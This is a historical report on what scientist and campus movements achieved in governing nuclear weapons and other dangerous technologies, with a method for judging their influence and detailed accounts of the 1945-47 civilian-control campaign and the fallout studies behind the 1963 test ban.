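# What Campus and Scientist Movements Achieved in Governing Dangerous Technology

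## What counts as an achievement, and how to tell

Since 1945, scientists and university students have repeatedly organised to control or stop technologies they considered dangerous, including nuclear weapons, missile defence, nuclear power and genetic engineering. Some of these campaigns were scientists' movements, in which working scientists took organised political action over how their own field was used. Others began with students who objected to the work of their own universities' laboratories. This report is about what these campaigns changed. Participants and historians have credited them with treaties, laws and safety rules, but those claims are hard to check, because a law that follows a campaign may have passed mainly for other reasons, and a laboratory that closes on one campus may reopen a few miles away.

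Eight episodes, most of them American, left enough of a record to compare:

- 1945 to 1947: atomic scientists lobbied for civilian control of nuclear energy.
- 1958 to 1963: scientists and citizens gathered evidence on radioactive fallout, in the years before a treaty banned all but underground nuclear tests.
- 1966 to 1973: students and faculty campaigned against weapons research at their universities.
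- 1968 to 1988: physicists opposed two successive American plans for missile defence.
- 1970s: scientists challenged the safety of nuclear reactors in government hearings.
- 1974 to 1976: biologists halted some of their own experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms and copying the result in a living cell) while they and the government worked out safety rules.
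- 1976 to 1977: the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated and regulated the same research.
- After 1977: biologists tried to restrain other lines of work in their field.

### How universities came to depend on federal money

Most of these disputes took place at universities because much of the research was done there. In 1940 the National Defense Research Committee, which organised American weapons research for the coming war, turned to universities instead of relying on government laboratories or industry. Killian (1982), in *A Brief Analysis of University Research and Development Efforts*, called the decision revolutionary and the first of its kind in the nation's history. The wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development later signed more than 800 contracts with nonprofit institutions, mainly universities, and spent over $330 million on them.

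Most secret projects on campus closed when the war ended. Universities continued to manage a few off campus, including the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, which the University of California ran. The open research that followed also depended heavily on military money. The Office of Naval Research helped universities rebuild their graduate science programmes, and the rest of the Defense Department adopted its way of writing contracts. According to *Disrupting Science* (Moore, 2007), federal funding for scientific research and education grew from $50 million in 1939 to nearly $15 billion in 1970, and most federal money for science between 1947 and 1960 came from the Defense Department. Vannevar Bush, who had run the wartime research office, helped give scientists the language to describe this military-funded work. *Scientists who Collaborate with the Military* (Hamblin, 2016) lists his 1945 report,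 *Science: The Endless Frontier*, among the publications that led scientists to stress how "basic" their work was.

A physicist who objected to weapons in 1965 might have depended on the Pentagon to fund a laboratory and several graduate students. Such researchers could withhold their work, and their universities had a good deal to lose. The Defense Department could turn elsewhere, because it already funded many universities and federal laboratories.

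### Five levels of effect

Many scholars of protest no longer sort campaigns into successes and failures. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) explains that a campaign can miss its stated goal and still win a great deal for the people it speaks for, or it can provoke a backlash that is worse than failure. It is more useful to ask where a campaign had an effect. Suppose the army pays a university laboratory to develop a crowd-control gas, and chemists at the university object.

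| Level of effect | What it could look like in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Public attention | Newspapers that had never mentioned the gas write about it every week. |
| The university's own rules | The faculty senate forbids contracts whose results professors may not publish. |
| Laboratory practice | The chemists move their tests of the gas into a sealed room. |
| Law or government policy | Congress forbids the army to use the gas on civilians. |
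| The course of the technology itself | Twenty years later, no army or police force anywhere has the gas. |

Laboratory practice here means which experiments researchers run, under what precautions, and for which sponsor. It needs its own level because researchers can change it without any law, and laws don't always change it. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, argues for this wider view, defining governance as how people shape and steer technologies, and regulation as only one part of that. Moore similarly argues that historians who look only at policy will miss what was done by protest movements that seek to change individuals or professions, and how later activists use earlier failures as models or warnings.

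Achievements in law and policy need finer divisions. Amenta and colleagues split the making of a law into four stages: getting the issue onto the agenda, settling the content of the bill, passing it, and putting it into effect. Protest has the most influence at the agenda stage, so we should expect less from it at the later stages, where a technology usually has to be restrained.

*Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay on technological restraint, points to a surprising number of cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a promising technology that many at the time thought inevitable. These cases show that restraint happens, but whether campaigners had much to do with it is a separate question.

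Effects at different levels can also conflict. Suh (2012), in *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond*, describes two common mismatches, using terms from the sociologist William Gamson. In "preemption", officials grant some of what a movement wants but keep its members out of decisions, while in "cooptation" they include the members but grant none of what the movement wants. Movements can also have effects that nobody sought. Moore argues that scientists who organised against military research between 1945 and 1975 helped to weaken scientists' own political authority by airing disputes that their colleagues had kept private. Over the same years, scientific knowledge became more important in political argument. Moore does not claim that the activists alone caused this, since new regulation and visible disasters such as thalidomide also contributed.

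### Eight tactics

The campaigns relied on a fairly small set of methods:

- Expert lobbying: scientists use their knowledge and standing to persuade legislators and officials, in testimony, in private meetings or on advisory committees.
- Producing independent data: researchers outside the responsible agency measure a hazard themselves and publish the results.
- Refusal pledges: researchers publicly promise not to take money for, or work on, a named programme.
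- Campus disruption: students or staff interrupt the university's normal business with strikes, sit-ins or blockades.
- Intervention in regulatory hearings: critics take part in the formal proceedings in which an agency grants a licence or writes a rule, and there contest the evidence.
- A moratorium set by researchers: scientists agree among themselves on a temporary halt to a defined kind of research.
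- Local legislation: a city or county regulates research or construction within its borders.
- Training people and placing them in jobs: a group teaches newcomers about a risk and helps them find work on reducing it, as student-run university AI safety groups do now.

Each tactic rests on a theory of how change happens, which determines the level at which an effect should appear. Moore compares the theories of three organisations. The pacifists of the Society for Social Responsibility in Science, founded around 1950, had little confidence in government and urged individual scientists to renounce military work. The Committee for Nuclear Information, from the late 1950s, gave citizens facts about fallout and trusted them to draw their own conclusions. Science for the People, from the late 1960s, turned to direct action, including the disruption of scientific meetings. It would be unfair to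 judge the Society for Social Responsibility in Science by its effect on legislation, because it was not trying to change the law.

A tactic that attracts supporters may be poor at persuading officials. Amenta and colleagues give the example of the Townsend Plan, a movement for old-age pensions that quickly gained almost a million members in 1934 but then could not present coherent testimony in Congress. Suh draws a similar distinction between disruption, which often helps put an issue on the agenda, and negotiation and persuasion, which may be better suited to getting a policy enacted.

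The last tactic on the list corresponds to what sociologists call "inclusion", when members of a movement take up government posts. In the United States, they are far more likely to be appointed than elected. Amenta and colleagues think inclusion can bring real benefits. They warn against counting officials who belong to the group a movement represents but never took part in the movement.

### Four tests of cause

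A campaign's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so any estimate of the effect rests on indirect evidence. Four tests can help in making that estimate.

The simplest test is timing. A campaign cannot have caused a decision that officials made before it began, and a decision made decades later is weak evidence of its influence. Scholars have not always been strict about this. Meyer (2000) points out in *Claiming Credit* that Gamson's classic study of American protest groups counted a group as successful if officials met its aims to any degree, even if other people had pressed for the same reform, and allowed up to seventy years for this to happen.

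Documents are better evidence if they show decision makers responding to the campaign. By the standard of Amenta and colleagues, a historian has to show that the campaign changed leaders' plans, the content of a proposal, the votes of representatives who were key to its passage, or how or how quickly officials carried it out. Evaluators call decisive evidence like this a "smoking gun". According to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, finding one strongly supports an explanation, while not finding one weakens the explanation without disproving it. Evidence that confirms one cause and rules out every other is rare. A memo written in the week of the decision should usually count for more than a memoir, whose writer knows how things turned out.

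Rival explanations are the hardest problem, because the events that provoke a protest often push governments in the same direction. Suh cites a study of the United States between 1956 and 1979, which found that women's activism and congressional support for women's issues rose together without one causing the other. More women had taken paid work, which helped both. According to a review of Marco Giugni's book *Social Protest and Policy Change*, it is virtually impossible to clearly link the volume of protest against the Vietnam War to spending on the war or to casualties.

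*Useless Protest?* (Giugni 2007) studied the American ecology, antinuclear and peace movements from 1975 to 1995 and found little or no effect on policy, except where protest coincided with support from political allies and favourable public opinion. This is discouraging for campaigns about nuclear technology, though Giugni measured policy by government spending, which would not show whether an experiment had become safer. The finding also complicates the search for rival explanations, because a sympathetic senator is not a rival explanation if the senator and the campaign were both necessary. The useful question is then whether the senator would have acted without the campaign.

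The last test is whether the contested work was displaced, meaning that it continued at another institution, in another form or under another sponsor. Laboratory divestment is an obvious example to check, because the university gives up ownership or management of a laboratory that then continues as a separate body, often with the same staff. A movement may still have had some effect if the work was displaced, since a move can delay a programme, add to its expenses and cause good people to leave.

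In the invented case of the gas, suppose that 200 chemists sign a refusal pledge in March and the university closes the laboratory in October. The timing is consistent with the pledge causing the closure, but the trustees had already discussed the laboratory's costs in January. In June the director writes to the trustees that four of the nine research posts are empty because candidates have signed the pledge. The letter is good evidence that the trustees knew about the pledge's effect before they closed the laboratory. But the army had cut its budget for the gas by a third that spring, and a similar laboratory closed at a university where nobody had campaigned, so the budget cut alone might have led to the closure. In December a private contractor hires the five remaining chemists and resumes the work forty miles away. The pledge probably hastened the closure, and it changed laboratory practice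 at one university. It may also have delayed the gas by a few months.

### Which campaigns get studied

Even careful tests mislead if the cases are unrepresentative, and these almost certainly are, because researchers write mostly about large, famous movements. Amenta and colleagues reviewed analyses of 54 movements or movement organisations published in leading sociology journals between 2001 and 2009. Labour, black civil rights and feminism had received the most newspaper coverage of these movements over the twentieth century, and 3 of the 24 analyses of them found weak influence or none. Of the 30 analyses of other movements, 13 found weak, no or negative influence. Part of that gap may be real, since large movements should have more power. Still, a reader who knew only the famous cases would think that protest works more often than it does. Campaigns about weapons are also at a disadvantage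 because military policy is among the things that movements find hardest to change.

Bosi and Uba (2021) note in *Collective Action Outcomes* that studies which start from a movement cannot account for change that happens without one. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has tried to start from the technologies instead, collecting about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment. He says that many still need much more investigation. Until someone does that work, nobody can say how often technologies stall without a campaign against them, and that rate is the most important comparison for judging whether a campaign had influence.

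Participants write much of the history. Killian, the source for the wartime contracts, was a former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one of the universities that held them, and describes the Navy's postwar support as "benign sponsorship". Meyer observes that the activist organisations that survive get to tell the story, and that these tend to be the moderate ones, so accounts of influence favour lobbying over mass protest. After the Cold War ended, Republicans credited Ronald Reagan's toughness and Democrats credited forty years of containment. Meyer thinks the evidence for both is very weak and that the peace movement deserved some of the credit. Meyer was not neutral either, having published an article in the magazine *Nuclear Times* titled "How We Helped End the Cold War".

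The bias does not always inflate a movement's achievements. Meyer also describes activists against US intervention in Central America who judged themselves failures, although a historian of their movement thought they had substantially influenced policy. Some historians are also harsh. *Redefining Science*, a history of American scientists and nuclear weapons in the Cold War, concludes that the US government ultimately withstood decades of effort by antinuclear scientists.

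An incomplete record probably understates what movements achieve by training people and placing them in jobs more than it understates any other tactic. In Meyer's example, a peace activist who joins a government arms control agency has to disown the movement as a condition of joining, and the activists outside soon disown the new official as too moderate. If that person later changes a policy, neither the official nor the movement has much reason to record where the idea came from.

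## The atomic scientists and civilian control of nuclear energy, 1945 to 1947

The earliest of the eight campaigns began inside the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. In 1945, scientists at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago twice tried and failed to influence how the government would use the bomb. After the war, they and colleagues from other laboratories turned to Congress and the press, and helped defeat an atomic energy bill that the Army wanted.

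### Two appeals during the war

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb, recommended using it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. After the physicist Arthur Compton briefed the Chicago staff, seven of them formed a committee under another physicist, James Franck, and finished their report on 11 June.

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, because foreign physicists already knew the basic facts of nuclear fission and the Soviet Union probably had its own uranium. A larger arsenal would not make the country safe either, since an enemy who struck first could still destroy its cities. That left an international agreement as the only protection, and the United States would lose the trust it needed to get one if it launched a surprise attack on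 Japan. The report therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb first in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. If the government thought an agreement unlikely, the report advised delaying even the demonstration, because the arms race would start the morning after it. Other countries might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

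Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June to give it to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. An aide falsely told Franck that Stimson was away, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), so Franck left the report with an assistant. Nobody knows whether Stimson read it. In a covering note, Compton complained that the committee had ignored the lives the bomb would probably save. On 16 June, Compton and three other senior physicists, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, advised the Interim Committee that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They doubted that any technical demonstration would persuade Japan to surrender.

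Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then tried to reach the president directly. He had helped start the bomb project in 1939 by drafting Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) asked Harry Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, he asked Truman to weigh the moral responsibilities involved. Szilard and 69 others at Chicago signed this version, dated 17 July, which was milder than an earlier draft opposing any use of the bomb.

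General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, insisted that the petition go through official channels. *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), also from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, traces the petition from Compton to the Army officer Kenneth Nichols and then to Groves, who did not send it to Stimson's office until August. An assistant there filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima. Groves's secrecy rules had also limited the number of signatures, since few of the project's workers knew they were making a bomb. The Army stopped the petition from circulating at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of circulating it.

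The Interim Committee had made its recommendation before Franck's committee met, and both appeals had to pass through people who disagreed with them. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the Franck Report, later recalled feeling "surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall". Better delivery probably would not have changed the outcome, because the government's most trusted physicists were giving the opposite advice.

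### The fight over the May-Johnson bill

War Department lawyers had meanwhile drafted a bill to govern atomic energy in peacetime. On 3 October 1945, Truman sent Congress a message urging quick action, and Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the bill the same day. According to the historian Wellerstein's *Liminal 1946* (2013), Groves and his colleagues assumed that Congress would largely accept their recommendations. May's House committee scheduled one day of hearings, on 9 October, and heard from supporters of the bill, including Groves and Vannevar Bush.

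Szilard brought copies of the bill to Chicago at about the same time, and the scientists there met that evening to discuss it. Drueding (2004), in *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, a history thesis that relies heavily on Alice Kimball Smith's standard account of the movement, sets out what worried them:

- The commissioners would work part-time, which would leave much of the power to a full-time administrator and deputy. Both could be military officers.
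- The commission would have full power over any research that involved fission or turned one element into another, on however small a scale.
- It could declare any information secret, and a scientist who broke its security rules could face ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine.
- The bill hardly mentioned peaceful uses of atomic energy and made no allowance for a future international agreement.

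The last of these caused the most alarm. Howard Curtis, a physicist at Oak Ridge, thought that foreign scientists who read the bill would conclude that the Americans were getting ready to bomb them.

The bill also divided the scientists from their wartime leaders. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence endorsed it in a telegram on 11 October. Herbert Anderson, a younger physicist who had been at the Chicago meeting, wrote that these "worthy men were duped" and had never seen the text. Oppenheimer soon told a congressional committee that he did not know much about the bill. Opposition was strongest at Chicago and Oak Ridge, where the Army had kept scientists from discussing their work with one another. At Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer had won them the right to talk freely, scientists were more willing to believe his assurances that the bill would improve.

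By 15 October several scientists were working out of a Washington hotel, meeting members of Congress and giving statements to the press. They protested that the hearings had lasted only one day. May allowed a second day on 18 October, when Szilard and Anderson testified against the bill. Compton, who had not signed the telegram, also objected to the bill's security provisions. TIME's *The Guilty Men* reported that May's committee, "flooded with scientists' protests", had begun to overhaul the bill. In the Senate, Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan delayed it with a procedural manoeuvre. On 31 October scientists from all the project's major laboratories founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, later the Federation of American Scientists, with a small office and one secretary.

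Truman withdrew his support before the end of the year. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes an analysis he received from John Snyder, who ran the office managing the return to a peacetime economy. Snyder criticised the bill for neglecting research into peaceful uses and thought a good law should draw on scientific expertise. The scientists had made the same complaints, so this is fairly good evidence that their case had reached the president, though Snyder may have come to his view independently.

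### How a few thousand scientists gained access

Briggle, in the encyclopedia entry *Federation of American Scientists*, writes that the movement had roughly 3,000 people, a minority of American scientists, but that about 90 percent of the scientists on the Manhattan Project supported the federation's mission. The federation had nearly 2,500 members by 1948, according to its own account, *Our History*. Its representatives were young, and only six of the 23 delegates in its Washington office in November 1945 were 35 or older.

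The atomic scientists had knowledge that Congress needed. Unlike the far larger pension movement behind the Townsend Plan, they could give coherent testimony, and their subject had been secret until August. Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, had created and chaired a special Senate committee on atomic energy. Its members spent much of November and December learning the physics, with the physicist Edward Condon as their adviser. Wellerstein thinks McMahon saw atomic energy as a chance to gain public attention. With that ambition and no expert staff of his own, McMahon had good reason to welcome the scientists.

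Others supplied the legal skills and large memberships that the scientists lacked. Edward Levi, a law professor at the University of Chicago, helped them argue against the bill. The League of Women Voters, the General Federation of Women's Clubs and a large federation of labour unions, the Congress of Industrial Organizations, backed civilian control. This fits Giugni's finding that protest affects policy mainly when protesters also have political allies and favourable public opinion.

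The scientists also appealed directly to the public. In 1945 Rabinowitch and the physicist John Simpson wrote an article for *Life* magazine, and members of the Chicago group founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Rabinowitch edited until his death in 1973. In 1946 the movement produced *One World or None*, a one-dollar book in which 17 contributors, five of them Nobel prizewinners, described what an atomic war would be like.

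### From McMahon's draft to the Act

McMahon introduced a substitute for the May-Johnson bill on 20 December 1945. It gave control to full-time civilian commissioners and left the bombs in civilian custody. Y-12's *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed*, a short history from the Oak Ridge weapons plant, quotes the clause that mattered most to researchers, which let anyone freely share "basic scientific information". The bill provided for "maximum liberality" with related technical information. Groves objected to the weak security, the small military role and the full-time posts, which he thought would put off eminent candidates.

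In February 1946 newspapers reported that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had sought atomic secrets. Wellerstein writes that Groves leaked the story, even though Groves did not think the Canadians had known anything important. According to Wellerstein, the story wrecked the campaign against secrecy. McMahon and his colleagues then became more cautious.

Vandenberg, who had delayed the May-Johnson bill, now proposed a military board that could appeal the civilian commission's decisions to the president. The Senate committee approved the amendment ten to one, with only McMahon opposed, according to Morrow's (1946) *Brass Hats Scheme to Keep Control of Atomic Energy* in the socialist newspaper *The Militant*. The final wording limited the board to matters of military application but let it decide which matters qualified. In April the committee also added strict secrecy rules.

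The Senate passed the bill on 1 June. The House then amended it to include a military member on the commission, FBI checks on anyone with access to secret data, and a maximum penalty of death for espionage. When the two chambers negotiated a final text, senators led by Vandenberg insisted on an all-civilian commission and won, TIME reported. The FBI checks and the death penalty stayed in the bill. Truman signed it on 1 August, and on 1 January 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over from the Army.

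The table compares the bill that the scientists fought with the U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the final form of McMahon's bill.

| | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon's bill as signed, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioners | Part-time, with a full-time administrator and deputy | Five, full-time, with no other job allowed |
| Military role | Officers could hold the top posts, but did not have to | No officers on the commission; a Military Liaison Committee could refer disputes to the secretaries of war and the navy, who could take them to the president; an officer had to run the weapons division |
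| Research | Commission had full power over work with fission, on any scale | Research needed no licence; commission had to supply material for independent work as far as practicable |
| Secrecy | Commission could ban the release of any information it chose | All data on atomic weapons, fissionable material and nuclear power stayed secret unless the commission released it |
| Maximum penalties for disclosure | 10 years and $100,000 for breaking a security rule; 30 years and $300,000 for intent to endanger US interests | 10 years and $10,000 for having reason to expect harm to the US or advantage to another country; 20 years and $20,000 for intending either; life or death if the offender meant to injure the US and the jury recommended it |

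### How much the scientists changed

In the usual account, the scientists took control of atomic energy away from the military. The political scientist John Mark Hansen gives a version of this account in *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*, published in The Atlantic, and the federation calls itself "instrumental" in passing a law that kept the arsenal under civilian control.

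One objection is that the May-Johnson bill also allowed civilian control. The president would have appointed the administrator and deputy with the Senate's consent and could have chosen civilians for both posts. Drueding, who is sympathetic to the movement, concludes that the bill was not an overt grab for military power. The law Congress passed instead required a military officer to run the weapons division, which the May-Johnson bill had not.

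The Act's secrecy rules fit the usual account even less well. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, judges that the controls in the 1946 Act went beyond any that Congress imposed before or afterwards. Officials normally have to decide to make information secret, but under the Act anything that fitted the definition of "restricted data" was secret from the moment it existed, even if a private researcher with no government contract had discovered it. The Act also barred the exchange of information on industrial uses with other countries until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked. This was close to the opposite of what the scientists had wanted. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied in Washington that month, called the final bill "terrible but not as bad as it might have been", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control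 in Atomic Bill*.

Still, the scientists probably stopped the May-Johnson bill. The president and the leaders of the Manhattan Project backed it, and May had planned to finish the hearings in a day. The delay began within days of the scientists' protests, and the second hearing was a direct response to them. Vandenberg and McMahon had their own reasons to slow the bill down, but probably no one else could have made the technical case against it so quickly. Without the campaign, Congress would probably have passed something close to the May-Johnson bill that autumn.

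The movement had less influence over what replaced the May-Johnson bill. McMahon's first draft was close to what the scientists wanted, but Congress then rewrote the secrecy sections over their objections. The full-time civilian commission and some protection for research survived. For instance, the AEC could not write publication bans into its research contracts beyond what the law already required. At least outside the restricted categories, these terms were better for university physicists' laboratory work than those the May-Johnson bill had threatened to impose.

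Civilian control also determined who held the weapons, though only for a few years. Under Truman, the AEC held almost the entire stockpile because officials feared that the military might use the bombs too soon. From the Eisenhower administration onward, the military held nearly all of them, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

The delay in passing a law had effects the scientists did not intend. If Congress had acted in October 1945, four months before the spy story broke, a later commission might have been free to loosen its own secrecy rules. But when Groves realised in November that no law was coming soon, he asked senior scientists to draw up the first systematic rules for declassifying the project's research. The AEC adopted these rules a year later.

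### International control and the arsenal

Most of the scientists thought domestic law mattered less than preventing an arms race. The government seemed to take up that aim in March 1946, when a panel led by David Lilienthal completed the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946). Oppenheimer gave the panel technical advice. The report became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson of the State Department. The panel proposed a United Nations agency that would control the world's uranium and inspect any plant that used a significant amount of it. Under its plan, countries could use atomic energy for peaceful purposes but not make weapons.

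The Franck committee had suggested a similar plan nine months earlier, which would have either rationed uranium ore or accounted for every pound mined. The federation says it influenced the American position at the United Nations, but the expert most directly involved was Oppenheimer, who had never joined the movement. The resemblance between the two plans is weak evidence for the federation's claim.

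Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal to the United Nations in June, and Baruch changed it. His version, the Baruch Plan, set out how to deal with violations, removed the Security Council veto over enforcement, and let the United States keep its bombs until the Soviet Union had proved it was not building any. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that the United States disarm first and that each country then police itself. In July the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. By September Baruch had told Truman that no agreement was in sight.

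Oppenheimer and others resented Baruch's changes and blamed them for sinking the plan. Wellerstein is more forgiving, since later arms control efforts ran into the same problems of inspection and punishment. The Soviet Union was also racing to build its own bomb in secret, and effective inspection would have required opening up a closed society. American scientists could pressure senators but had no comparable way to influence Stalin, so a better plan or a larger campaign at home would probably have failed as well.

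With no international agreement, the civilian commission took over the job of making weapons. The Act required it to pursue peaceful uses, but only so far as national defence and security allowed, and required the president to approve its weapons work at least once a year. Lilienthal, its first chairman, had hoped to run a fairly open programme, but in Wellerstein's judgement he ended up doing almost the opposite. Before Congress broke it up in the 1970s, the AEC expanded the stockpile from a few bombs to many thousands, including hydrogen bombs. The campaign changed who was in charge of nuclear weapons, but there is little sign that it reduced the number built.

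### Security investigations and decline

Scientists who had spoken out were vulnerable because much of their work required a security clearance. Two government lists drawn up after the war sort the signers of Szilard's petition into "Important" and "Not Important" and give the dates when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition and its signers' job titles, thinks officials used the lists to retaliate against the signers. Few signers continued in weapons work, though some stayed away on moral grounds.

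The movement also began to police itself. In the summer of 1946 the National Committee for Atomic Information, its public education body, dismissed its director, Daniel Melcher. Drueding cites FBI documents showing that the committee wanted to remove any possible communist influence, though it gave other reasons for the dismissal. From 1947 more scientists with left-wing connections had trouble getting the clearances that the new Act required for anyone handling restricted data.

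The best-known case was Condon, McMahon's former adviser, who by then headed the National Bureau of Standards. In 1948 members of the House Un-American Activities Committee attacked him, partly for belonging to a society that promoted scientific exchange with the Soviet Union. Scientific organisations protested, including the American Association of Immunologists, whose history *Immunology and Culture* recounts the episode. The committee never proved anything against Condon, but he remained under suspicion for the rest of his career.

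By 1949 the federation was trying to limit the damage. Congress was considering FBI investigations even for students on AEC fellowships who did no secret work, and the Federation of American Scientists (1949) asked members in its newsletter to send telegrams to their senators. In internal memos, it also told members to separate their political opinions from scientific facts, a distinction the movement had largely ignored in 1945.

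Drueding dates the effective end of the movement to 1950 and blames the investigations more than the deadlock at the United Nations. Membership figures give this view some support, since the federation still had nearly 2,500 members in 1948, well after hopes for international control had faded. But money was also short, and Briggle points out that the government was hiring more scientists as advisers, which gave them another way to be heard. The federation survived as a much smaller group, with an annual budget of about $7,000 by 1969.

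## Fallout, baby teeth and the 1963 test ban

The postwar scientists' lobby had largely collapsed by 1950. Scientists returned to nuclear politics after March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll was far more powerful than its designers expected. The explosion dropped radioactive debris, or fallout, on Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Two of the best-known scientific campaigns between the Bikini test and the treaty began at Washington University in St. Louis.

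### How fallout reached children's teeth

A large nuclear explosion carries radioactive material into the stratosphere. Rain and snow bring it down over months or years, often thousands of miles away. One of its most hazardous components is strontium-90, which takes about 28 years to lose half its radioactivity and is chemically similar to calcium. The Committee for Nuclear Information's *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet from about 1960, traces the route into the body. Plants absorb both elements from the soil, cows eat the plants, and children drink the milk, which supplied about half the strontium-90 in the human diet. A growing child builds the strontium into bones and teeth, where it irradiates nearby tissue, including bone marrow, so scientists especially feared bone cancer and leukaemia.

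Teeth also preserve a record of fallout, because the crown of a tooth keeps whatever it took in while forming, whereas bone slowly replaces its minerals. The crowns of the front baby teeth form before birth and in the first months afterwards, and children lose these teeth at about seven, so a tooth lost in 1958 contained fallout from about 1951. Rosenthal, in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*, found that the front teeth of bottle-fed children held about 0.63 times as much strontium-90 per gram of calcium as the milk sold when the teeth were forming.

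### Pauling's petition

On 15 May 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling, a Nobel prizewinner from the California Institute of Technology, spoke about fallout in the chapel of Washington University. The audience responded so enthusiastically that he drafted an appeal to other scientists. Pauling (1957) told the geneticist Joshua Lederberg that he had written it with the help of two professors, the biologist Barry Commoner and Edward Condon, the physicist whom congressmen had attacked in 1948.

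*An Appeal by Scientists to the Governments and People of the World* (1957), held in the NCBS Archives, called for an immediate international agreement to stop all nuclear tests. It argued that any added radiation damaged human health and would increase the number of children born with serious defects. It also argued that an agreement was feasible while only three countries had the bomb, and that if more countries acquired it, an "irresponsible national leader" might start a nuclear war.

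About 2,000 American scientists signed Pauling's petition within weeks. In a letter to President Eisenhower dated 4 June 1957, now at the National Library of Medicine, Pauling wrote that very few biologists had declined to sign, but many physicists had because they felt they had no personal knowledge of the dangers. That autumn he invited scientists in other countries to sign, and on 13 January 1958 he submitted the petition to the United Nations on behalf of himself and 9,234 others, according to Oregon State University's *Ava Helen and Linus Pauling Papers, 1873-2013*. Time reported that the petition eventually had 11,021 signers from 49 countries.

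Opponents mostly attacked Pauling's politics. His collected clippings include the headline "Bomb Ban Petitioner Cited as Red Fronter". A Senate subcommittee questioned him twice in 1960 and then accused him of "consistent pro-Soviet bias", as The Press' *Pro-Soviet Bias* (1961) reported. The subcommittee alleged that communists had exploited his petition, but even if they had, the petition's claims about radiation could still have been true.

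### The Baby Tooth Survey

A month after helping with the petition, Commoner wrote to Pauling about organising a local group to inform the public about fallout, in a letter quoted in The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014). The Greater St. Louis Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information held its founding meeting in the spring of 1958. Edna Gellhorn, a former president of the city's League of Women Voters, organised it. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, the 185 charter members included 93 women, 36 doctors and a dozen clergy.

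That August the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed in *Nature* that scientists collect baby teeth to measure children's exposure. Bone from autopsies was scarce, and most of it came from adults. The committee began its Baby Tooth Survey in December under the physician Louise Reiss. She wanted 50,000 teeth a year because the laboratory had to pool many for each measurement.

Schools, libraries and drugstores handed out forms, and children's television programmes advertised the survey. Each child who sent a tooth received a button reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science". The forms asked where the mother had lived during pregnancy, where the child had lived as a baby, and whether the child drank breast milk or formula. Volunteers, most of them women, catalogued the teeth, and dentists checked them for cavities and fillings. Staff grouped the teeth by type and the child's year of birth. At first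 a commercial laboratory in New Jersey measured the strontium-90 in the teeth. Washington University's dental school took over this work in 1961, crushing the teeth and measuring them with a radiation counter shielded with steel from a First World War battleship. The survey had collected more than 300,000 teeth when it ended in 1970, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*.

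Reiss published the first results in *Science* in November 1961. *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth* covered 20,439 teeth collected in 1959 and 1960, and showed that teeth and bone took up strontium-90 and calcium in the same ratio. Strontium-90 levels were more than three times as high in children born in 1954 as in those born in 1951. The table adds later figures from Rosenthal, whose laboratory continued the measurements. A picocurie is about two radioactive decays a minute.

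| Year of birth | Strontium-90 in front baby teeth (picocuries per gram of calcium) | Approximate year the teeth fell out |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 | 0.17 | 1958 |
| 1952 | 0.20 | 1959 |
| 1954 | 0.57 | 1961 |
| 1956 | 2.19 | 1963 |
| 1957 | 2.79 | 1964 |
| 1958 | 3.46 | 1965 |
| Late 1963 to early 1964 | 10.6 | 1970 to 1971 |

The strontium-90 levels in the teeth of children born in 1963 could not have influenced the test ban treaty, because those children still had their baby teeth when President Kennedy signed it that year. *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity*, from the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health, gives a popular but mistaken account in which the treaty followed after Kennedy and the Senate learned that these children had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950.

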